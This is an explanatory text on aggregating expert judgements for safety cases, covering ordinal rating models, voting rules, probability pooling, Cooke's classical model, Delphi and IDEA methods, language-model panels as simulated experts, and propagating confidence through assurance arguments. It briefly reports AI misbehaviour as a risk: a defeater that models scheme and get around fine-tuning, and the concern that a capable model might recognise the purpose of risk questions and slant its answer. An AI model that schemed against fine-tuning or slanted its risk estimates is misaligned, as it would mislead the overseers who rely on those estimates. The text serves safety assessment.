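The analyst has to estimate three cut-points for each assessor and one strength for each claim. Adding the same amount to every cut-point and strength doesn't change the model's predictions, so the analyst can set one strength to zero. With five assessors and m claims, that leaves 15 + m − 1 unknowns and 5m ratings. One claim gives 5 ratings for 15 unknowns. The ratings first outnumber the unknowns at four claims, which give 20 ratings for 18 unknowns. Reliable estimates need many more ratings than that because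 each rating contains random error.

If the panel rates only one claim, even unlimited ratings can't show whether that claim is strong. The formula contains only the difference between a cut-point and the claim's strength, so a weak claim rated by a lenient panel gets the same ratings as a strong claim rated by a strict one. If all five assessors could rate claim A a thousand times, forgetting their answer each time, an analyst would learn which of them are stricter than the others, but not whether the claim is strong.

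An analyst can get an answer by assuming that all the assessors have the same cut-points, but the model was supposed to measure how they differ. Bayesian methods can also produce an answer from five ratings, but that answer will mostly reflect the analyst's starting assumptions. It would be better to have the assessors rate a few dozen older claims first and use those ratings to estimate how strict each assessor is.

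Three assessors rated claim B above claim A, and two rated it below. Differences in strictness can't explain this split, because without random error no assessor, however strict, would give the stronger claim a lower rating. The model can only treat the disagreement as random error, even if the two critics had good reasons.

### What goes wrong with averages

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordered words as evenly spaced numbers can lead researchers to find differences that do not exist, miss ones that do, and put two groups in the wrong order. They surveyed articles mentioning Likert scales (ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three psychology journals, and every article that analysed ordinal data had treated it as numerical.

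A small calculation shows how all three errors arise. Suppose large panels rate four claims, everyone has cut-points at −1, 0 and 1, and opinions of each claim follow a bell curve. The last column gives the average with equally spaced scores from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Mean opinion | Standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Q | 1.5 | 2 | 0.76 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 0.82 |
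| S | 3.5 | 2 | 0.95 |

P and Q have the same mean opinion, but their scores differ widely. P and S have the same score, although the mean opinion of S is much higher. R has a higher mean opinion than P but a lower score. The scale stops at "acceptable", so the most enthusiastic assessors of Q, R and S can't express their full opinion, while the doubters' ratings still lower the average.

Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings per person does not solve the problem, and that there is no sure way to detect it from the averages. They recommend ordered probit models, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit them with free software.

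This is a strong argument against trusting average scores, but it doesn't show that a safety board should always prefer the claim with the higher mean opinion in the model. In the example, 84% of assessors call P "acceptable" and almost nobody calls it "rejectable", while 69% call R "acceptable" and 7% call it "rejectable". P has more ratings at or above every word on the scale, so it has the higher average under any scores that respect the order. The model puts R ahead only because it assumes that the bell curve continues far beyond "acceptable", where no ratings can test that assumption.

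*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking whether one distribution is ahead at every word on the rating scale before comparing medians or averages. The distributions for claims A and B cross, so neither medians nor averages describe the difference properly.

### Split panels and lukewarm panels

Schnuerch and colleagues describe a hypothetical survey in which 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. The median answer is "rarely" for the Marines and "often" for the students. But 30 Marines answer "always", compared with 20 students, so someone who read only the medians would overlook the group most in need of help.

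The same thing can happen with safety claims. If two assessors rate a claim "rejectable", one "tolerable" and two "acceptable", the median is "tolerable", the same as for claim A. Claim A needs better evidence or a better detector, but when the panel is split, the first step is to find out what the assessors who chose "rejectable" know.

Van der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a measure of agreement that runs from 1, when everyone picks the same word, through 0, when the ratings are spread evenly over all the words, to −1, when half the panel is at each end. It needs at least three words, and no scores for them. For claim B, the calculation goes like this:

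1. Divide the ratings into layers, each with the same number of ratings for every word it includes. The first layer has two "rejectable" and two "acceptable" ratings. The second has the remaining "acceptable".
2. Give each layer a score of U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)), where K is the number of words on the scale and S is the number in the layer. To find U, look at every set of three words, in order. Let G be the number of sets in which the layer includes the outer two words but not the middle one, and T the number in which it includes the middle word and just one of the others. Then U = ((K − 2)T − (K − 1)G)/((K − 2)(T + G)), or 1 if T and G are both zero. The first layer has T = 0 and G = 2, so U is −1.5 and the score is −1. The second layer has only one word and scores 1.
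3. Average the scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each layer: (4 × (−1) + 1 × 1)/5 = −0.6.

Claim A scores 1. Relabelling does not affect the score, but the score still depends on which words are on the form. If two assessors say "tolerable" and three say "acceptable", agreement is 0.73. Adding the word "good" between those two lowers it to 0.33, even if nobody changes their rating. The measure is useful for finding the most disputed claims among several hundred. For a single claim, a board can instead print the number of assessors who chose each word.

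### A vote, a median or a veto

A safety board often only has to accept or reject a claim. One rule is to accept it if most assessors give it at least the required rating. With an odd number of assessors, this gives the same result as checking whether the median meets that rating. If the required rating is "tolerable", claim A passes by five votes to none and claim B by three to two. If it is "acceptable", A fails and B still passes. A veto rule, which rejects a claim if any assessor rates it below the required rating, rejects B in both cases and accepts A only when the required rating is "tolerable".

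Suppose each of five assessors has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim and a 10% chance of rejecting a true one, and they make their mistakes independently. The panel's error rates are then:

| Rule | Accepts a false claim | Rejects a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| At least three must accept | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| At least four must accept | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five must accept (veto) | 0.03% | 41% |

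The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, a simple majority is best only when accepting a false claim is less than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a true one. Requiring four votes is best for ratios between about 1.4 and 51, and the veto, which requires all five votes, is best above that. The ratios used earlier were 99 for A and 9 for B, so the board should require all five votes for A and four for B. B would then fail under either line.

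These figures overstate the veto's advantage because they assume that experts make mistakes independently. If 5% of false claims come with a faulty test report that convinces every expert, the veto accepts about 5.0% of false claims and the majority rule accepts 10.5%. The majority rule then accepts about twice as many false claims as the veto, rather than 181 times as many, and the veto still rejects 41% of true claims.

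Each rule also leads to its own kind of mistake. A vote can release a product despite a serious objection, because a critic who found a fatal fault counts for no more than a supporter who skimmed the report. A median, unlike a vote, shows how good the middle assessor thinks the claim is, but a board may read a median of "acceptable" as general approval when two of its five members wanted to reject the claim. A veto can stop a sound product because one person made a mistake. It can also discourage honesty, since an assessor who knows that "rejectable" will block a release may choose "opposable" to avoid the argument.

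The rules can be combined. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* describes a procedure for assigning risk levels to intelligence reports that weighs the analysts who support a level separately from those who oppose it, so that a strong enough minority can block the majority's choice. A safety board could provisionally use the median and let any "rejectable" rating suspend the decision until someone has answered the critic's written reasons. For claim B, someone would check whether the detector braked for a poster at a bus stop. If it did, the three supporters may want to change their ratings. If the critics misread the log, the claim can go ahead without anyone having to outvote them.

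## Pooling probabilities and weighting experts

If experts give probabilities instead of words, nobody has to guess what the words mean, but someone still has to combine the numbers. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that claim A (that the pedestrian detector finds people early enough for the car to brake) is false. Two say 0.001 and the third says 0.1. With an acceptance threshold of 0.99, the company can accept the claim only if the combined probability is at most 0.01. The two standard ways of combining the numbers give results on opposite sides of that limit.

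### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is a weighted average. If expert i gives the probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, then

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

With equal weights, this gives (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1)/3 = 0.034, so the company rejects the claim.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean. For a claim that is either true or false, it multiplies the experts' odds, each raised to the power of the expert's weight:

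p/(1 − p) = Π (pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^wᵢ.

The odds here are 0.001001, 0.001001 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is 0.00481, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0048, so the company accepts the claim.

The linear pool depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. If the other two changed their answers from one in a thousand to one in a million, the linear pool would fall only from 0.034 to 0.033, while the logarithmic pool would fall a hundredfold, to 0.00005.

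Each pool has a property that the other lacks. The linear pool gives an event the same total probability however finely the analyst divides it. Suppose two experts each see a 10% chance of a serious fault. One puts 9% on a fault at night and 1% on a fault in rain, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% for each fault and 10% in total. The logarithmic pool also gives 10% if the analyst asks only whether there is a fault. But if the analyst pools the probabilities of a night fault, a rain fault and no fault separately, then rescales the results to add up to one, the logarithmic pool gives a 6.25% chance of a fault, although both experts said 10%.

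The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better. Suppose the three original experts learn of a test result that they all consider ten times as likely if claim A is false as if it is true. The logarithmic pool rises to 0.046 whether the experts update first or the analyst pools first. The linear pool gives 0.18 if the experts update first and 0.26 if the analyst pools first. Pooling first gives the higher figure because the third expert had considered the bad result more likely than the others had, and updating the pool in effect gives that expert more weight.

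Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, chose the linear pool because of two other problems with the logarithmic one. If a single expert gives a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the others think. If two experts give barely overlapping ranges for a quantity, the logarithmic pool can put most of its probability between them, on values that neither expert thought likely.

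The choice between 0.034 and 0.0048 should depend on why the experts disagree. If they have rival accounts of how the detector works, and each account is equally likely to be correct, the probability is ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 0.001, which is the linear pool. If they have read the same evidence but misjudge its strength, some putting the odds ten times too high and others ten times too low, the logarithmic pool cancels the errors.

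Neither pool gives the right answer if the third expert has found a record of a failed test that the others haven't read. Once all three have read it, they might agree on 0.1, or on 0.001 if the third expert had misread it.

### Shared evidence

With equal weights, both pools give a result between the experts' lowest and highest probabilities. If the experts have separate evidence, the right answer may lie outside that range. Suppose five assessors start with even odds on claim A, and each then sees evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If all five read the same report, the answer is still 80%.

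Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of n experts all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The panel is therefore equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. If the evidence follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, their combined odds are 4 to the power of 1.67, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. Adding more assessors helps very little. At this correlation, even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two independent experts, and the probability stays below 94.2%.

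An analyst can't estimate the correlation from one set of answers, but can ask which reports each expert relied on. If the two experts who said 0.001 both took it from the same simulator report, the analyst could count them as one expert. The linear pool then rises to 0.05. The logarithmic pool, which had met the company's limit only because the report was counted twice, rises to 0.0104, just above that limit.

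### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights assume that every expert deserves the same trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts and weighting them by their results. His method, published in 1991, is called the classical model. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual version, which works as follows:

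1. The analyst collects questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't, such as the results of tests they have not seen.
2. For each question, every expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.
3. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
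4. The analyst calculates a calibration score and an information score for each expert, and multiplies them to get the expert's weight.
5. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst rescales the other weights to add up to one and uses them in a linear pool.

For the calibration score, let N be the number of questions, sₖ the share of true answers in bin k, and pₖ the share that should be there. The analyst calculates

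T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and looks up the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. That chance is the score. It is roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that bin k covers, the score for the question is

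Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the analyst averages it over all the questions.

Suppose the interval for a detector's miss rate runs from 0 to 20%. A cautious expert gives 2%, 4% and 8%, which scores 0.88. A bold expert gives 3%, 4% and 5%, which scores 1.79. If they answer 20 such questions with the same average information, the results might be:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
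|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 98% |
| Bold | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.79 | 0.011 | 2% |

The bold expert's ranges are twice as informative, but they missed the truth 8 times out of 20, when they should have missed it about 2 times. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can rarely gain weight by giving narrow ranges that turn out wrong.

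The analyst sets the cut-off by trying different values, scoring each resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose pool scores best. Any cut-off above 0.006 would exclude the bold expert.

### The dispute over its record

Goossens, Cooke and colleagues, in *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft*, describe applications of the method to nuclear plants, volcanoes, aviation, banking and other fields. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, review 33 later studies, from 2006 to March 2015. In those studies, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, but overall the weighted pool was more accurate and more informative than an equally weighted one.

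However, these comparisons can favour the classical model by design. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to an earlier comparison covering 45 studies. The comparison measured success as the product of calibration and information, which the classical model uses to set weights. It also tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so it could not show whether they would work on other questions.

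The obvious remedy is to set the weights with some of the questions and test the pool on the rest. Cooke (2013) notes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that various authors have tried this since the Delft data became available in 2008. He writes in Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* that he and Colson have shown that the method works out of sample for the studies after 2006. But if a study has ten questions and the analyst sets the weights with five, those weights are much less reliable than the ones the study used, which makes the test unfair to the method. If the analyst uses nine, the one remaining question gives little information about calibration.

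Researchers outside Delft have found less of an advantage for the classical model over equal weights. Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Clemen, in which the classical model's results were more informative but less well calibrated, and a 2009 analysis by Lin and Cheng, in which the two methods did about equally well. They also cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

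Other critics point out that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, under which experts always get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Calleo adds that the score assumes independent test questions. If one unexpected event affects ten of the answers, a good expert may miss all ten and look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test, which should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts, rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

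The evidence for testing experts is stronger than the evidence for this way of weighting them. When most experts give inaccurate ranges, a company should want to know whether its own assessors do too, even if it then weights them equally.

### Test questions for a learned system

Goossens and colleagues say test questions should closely resemble the quantities of interest. That is easy in some fields. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones. Williams and colleagues report advice that predictions make better test questions than past events, presumably because nobody can already know the answer.

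For a new pedestrian detector, the company could ask its assessors to predict:

- the miss rate of the previous version in a test whose results they have not seen,
- how much the miss rate will change after the next retraining,
- how many times the car will brake for no reason in its first 1,000 kilometres on the track,
- how much worse a published detector did when its developers tried it in another country.

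If all the answers come from one simulator, a fault in its lighting could shift them all, so the company should draw the questions from several sources. Calleo calculates that when every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however large it is.

The questions also need to be recent. An assessor who predicted the old detector's results well may not understand the new one, especially if its developers have changed the network or the training data.

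Companies can only test assessors on things that happen often enough to measure. Someone who gives good ranges for miss rates near 7% has not shown that they can tell a 0.1% chance that a claim is false from a 1% chance. By the same arithmetic as for test runs without a failure, checking the 0.1% figure directly would take about 3,000 independent claims with that rating, all of which turned out true, and no developer has such a record.

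Experts may refuse to give such figures. When a researcher at Delft studied the reliability of landfill sites, experts were reluctant to estimate the probability of each kind of failure because there was too little field evidence. The researcher instead asked them to compare failures in pairs and say which was more likely. Comparing every pair among 20 items takes 190 judgements, and the answers show where an expert is inconsistent. The method produces a ranking, but Goossens and colleagues note that it provides no assessment of uncertainty. The company could use it to decide which of its safety claims to worry about first, but not to determine whether any of them meets a threshold of 0.99.

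### Delphi, IDEA and the effects of discussion

Experts who see each other's reasons may be able to correct a misunderstanding that a formula can't. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, lets them share those reasons without meeting. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

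The IDEA protocol (for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version with open discussion. The experts first give private estimates, then discuss them as a group, then give second estimates in private, which the analyst combines. For each quantity, an expert answers four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
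- How confident are you that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values?

Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence. But a range of 2% to 8% for the miss rate is a weaker claim at 70% confidence than at 90%, so the analyst has to convert the experts' ranges to a common confidence level before comparing them.

Discussion helps when experts have different information or have understood the question differently. It can do harm when they defer to a senior colleague or move towards the majority without learning anything new. Their second estimates will then agree more closely but be less independent, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer, but experts can still move towards an anonymous average. Keeping the first estimates lets a reader see how much they agreed before the discussion.

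The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Goossens and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, which found that groups tend to beat the average individual, that the best individual often beats the group, and that simple mathematical rules seemed to do better than group interaction. But Williams and colleagues got better results from SHELF, a method in which experts discuss their separate estimates and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe. When experts used it to help plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, it did better than both equal weights and the classical model, and all three did better than the individual experts. The study had only one group answering a few questions, so it doesn't overturn the earlier review.

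### Language models in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 work on safety cases for frontier AI, ran a Delphi process with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now far behind the best ones. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, saw a summary of the panel's answers, and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least from round to round.

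They validated the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd on these questions, even though the crowd's final forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news. Panel members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

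Forecasters can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, someone who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the crowd's, which can help calibration but also makes them less useful for telling which events are more likely. The Brier score would have been a better test because it penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

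Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters for a safety case on cyberattacks. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, between 62% and 73% for six of the others, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The researchers ran the whole process ten times, and the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

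The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its answers are accurate. Each run averages many outputs from the same model, so a mistake the model makes consistently will appear in all ten runs. Giving more weight to copies that change their answers least also favours repeatability, since a copy that doesn't change its answer in response to a good argument looks more reliable than one that does. The Metaculus test provides some evidence of accuracy for news events, but nobody has a record of how often defeaters like these turn out to be justified. Some of them are also too vague to check, such as the claim that risks "may" outpace monitoring.

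### Newer tests

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested stronger models on quantities with known values. They gave a panel of five simulated experts the scores of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, withheld one score, and asked the panel to predict it. Across three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other scores as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the predictions relied on prior information about the agents.

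This is evidence of accuracy, but on an easier task than assessing most safety claims. The panel could see how similar agents had done, whereas an assessor of a new detector may have nothing comparable. The models' ranges were also much less reliable than their best guesses and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models didn't attach a confidence level to these ranges, but an analyst who treated them as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty.

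Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the simulated experts disagreed, using questions from an earlier study of ransomware:

| Comparison | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Telling one model to play five people produces answers that differ little, and most of the difference disappears after the personas are given a summary. Answers from two different models differ almost as much after a summary as before it. An analyst who wants to measure uncertainty should therefore use several models and keep their first answers. Even that may not be enough, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share its errors.

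Because models are cheap to rerun, a company could use them to find ambiguous questions before it pays human experts to answer them. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates of the ransom were far below those of human experts. The briefing gave both the average ransom paid, $550,000, and the 30% chance that a victim pays. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6% of the human median.

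### Current practice in AI risk models

The most developed use of these methods in AI safety is a procedure for estimating how much AI adds to a risk such as cybercrime. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate how these quantities would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

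A computer then combines the answers by simulation. On each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, and calculates the total loss. Over many runs, this amounts to a linear pool with equal weights. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. If one expert gives each of two successive attack steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 30%, the average chance that both steps succeed is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 5%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first would give 20% × 20% = 4%.

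Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wide ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, but others hardly did so. One expert's estimate of a risk factor with AI was only a third of the figure given for the same factor without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that figure.

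The researchers put the same questions to five simulated experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human average was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values had pulled it up, as often happens with a linear pool.

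Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts were clearly mistaken in one respect. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that this model could also solve all the easier ones. Agreement with human experts is not a reliable standard either. Lorenz and Fritz report that in an earlier study, two human panels answering the same questions about malware differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-5.1 and one of the panels. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

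*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed who or what should provide risk estimates. Specialists who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce. Good general forecasters are easier to find but may not know enough about the technical details. Language models are cheap, but nobody has shown that their estimates of such risks are accurate in absolute terms. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular. A model that underestimates what AI can do may carry that error into its risk estimates, and a more capable one might recognise the purpose of the question and slant its answer. Policymakers may also trust a model less than a human expert, even where the model forecasts better.

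Jackson and colleagues favour combining model estimates with human oversight, and call for more validation. The company with the pedestrian detector could start with test questions. It could withhold its next track results from its assessors and several language models, ask each for 5%, 50% and 95% values, and see whose ranges contain the results.

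## Combining judgements across the parts of a safety argument

After a company has combined its experts' judgements of each subclaim, it still has to work out how confident to be in the top claim. Analysts do this by propagation, which means calculating confidence in the claims that rest directly on the evidence and then moving up the argument one step at a time. Each step needs a rule for combining several figures into one, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the figures do.

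### From a test report to a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby split the lowest step in two. A "measured" claim records what a test found, for example that the pedestrian detector missed 12 of 400 people on the track. A "useful" claim states what that result implies for the system, for example that the detector will miss no more than 7% of people on the road. The measured claim should be close to certain, so nearly all the doubt is in inferring road performance from the track result.

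A step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning holds. For example, it might state that the people on the track were as varied as those on the road. For a step with a single subclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence figures for the subclaim, the inference and the sideclaim. If these are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the result is 0.684.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

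Suppose the top claim is true only if claim A (that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake) and claim B (that it does not mistake other objects for pedestrians) are both true. The company is 95% confident in each. If A and B are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. This is the product rule. For n subclaims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, it gives

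confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum of doubts does not assume independence. Let dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ be the doubt about subclaim i. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

or zero if the doubts add up to more than one. Mathematicians call this the Fréchet lower bound. For A and B it gives 0.90, which is exact if the two claims can't both be false. If they are always true or false together, the right answer is 0.95. Dependence between A and B can therefore move the result only between 0.90 and 0.95.

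The number of subclaims matters much more. Barrett and colleagues, who used a panel of language models to estimate probabilities for their safety case, applied both rules to a small part of its argument about cyber misuse. The part had seven components. To reach 95% confidence overall, each component needs

- 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927 under the product rule, or
- 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929 under the sum of doubts.

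Both come to about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about uncertain future events, and a whole safety case has far more than seven components. If an argument needed 350 elements to be true, each would have to reach about 99.986%. Barrett and colleagues also note that the result applies to independent claims that must all be true, and that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better.

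### Why the two rules fell out of favour

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules for Assurance 2.0, but in their December 2025 report they no longer recommend either for general use. They object that the calculated confidence falls at every level, so the top claim always gets a very low figure. They also object that the result hardly depends on how the argument works.

The objection about how the argument works is strong. Suppose track tests give 95% confidence in claim A, and the team adds simulations that separately give 90%. If an analyst enters the simulations as another subclaim, the product rule lowers confidence in A from 95% to 85.5%, even though the team now has more evidence for A.

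The complaint about low figures is weaker, because a low figure may be correct if a system is safe only when every subclaim is true. Many small doubts can then add up to a large one, as with the twenty "high" ratings discussed earlier.

### A formula for each kind of step

The 2025 report replaces the two general rules with several formulas. The analyst chooses one for each step according to why the step has more than one subclaim. The table applies them to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

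| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent lines of support for the same claim | 1 − d₁d₂d₃ | 0.997 |
| Contained: one line covers everything the others cover | Largest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | 0.90 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the risk | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.86 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before it | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.76 |
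| Product rule | c₁c₂c₃ | 0.61 |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 |

The weights in the partitioned row are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the conditional probabilities in the cumulative row are 0.89 and 0.95. The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. Misjudging the relation between the subclaims can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging the subclaims themselves.

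Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate a diverse step with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. They picture each method as eliminating a share of the reasons the claim might be false. If the methods are independent, static analysis eliminates 90% of the doubt that testing leaves, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and confidence is 99.5%.

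They then multiply by confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods really are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result is 0.8955. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right, because the test results are still valid if static analysis turns out to add nothing. A better calculation uses 0.995 if the sideclaim is true and 0.95 if it is false:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

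The formula also ignores what the assessors believed before they saw any evidence. Under Bayes' rule, if two independent pieces of evidence would separately lead to odds of 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, the combined odds are 19 × 9 divided by the starting odds. From even odds, that is 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's figure. But if the assessors were already 90% confident at the start, static analysis has not changed their confidence, and the correct combined figure is 95%.

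The difference is largest when the evidence is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two subclaims at 49% each combine to 74% under independence. But if each 49% is the probability that the claim is true, and the assessors started at even odds, each piece of evidence counts slightly against the claim, and together they should lower it to 48%. The formula that gives 74% makes sense only if "49% confidence" means that the evidence has removed 49% of the reasons for doubt. An assessor could easily supply the wrong kind of number, especially as their report also defines confidence as the probability that a claim is true.

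**A partitioned step.** In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

With 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three parts are separate and complete, the result is 89.6%.

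This formula is right for a single occasion. If 60% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in daylight, 30% at dusk and 10% at night, and the detector works with those three probabilities, it has a 90.5% chance of working at the next encounter. But a claim that every hazard is under control is false if even one subclaim is false. The chance that all three subclaims are true can't exceed the lowest of their probabilities, 80%. It is 68% if they are independent, and could be as low as 65% if they are not. For such a claim, the 90.5% is the average share of the risk that is under control, and a board would be mistaken to treat it as the probability that the system has no uncontrolled hazard.

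**Contained and cumulative steps.** Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the contained formula except as a cautious figure when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent. The cumulative formula suits a sequence of events. For example, Barrett and colleagues' safety case includes a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect a new kind of attack within one day, the developer has to revise the safety case within five more days, and staff have to take the system offline within one more. Barrett and colleagues put confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts total 115%, so the sum of doubts gives zero confidence, while the product gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here because each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

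### When subclaims share a cause

For more complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In their software testing example, engineers write a program from a specification, and testers use the same specification to build an "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause errors in both the program and the oracle.

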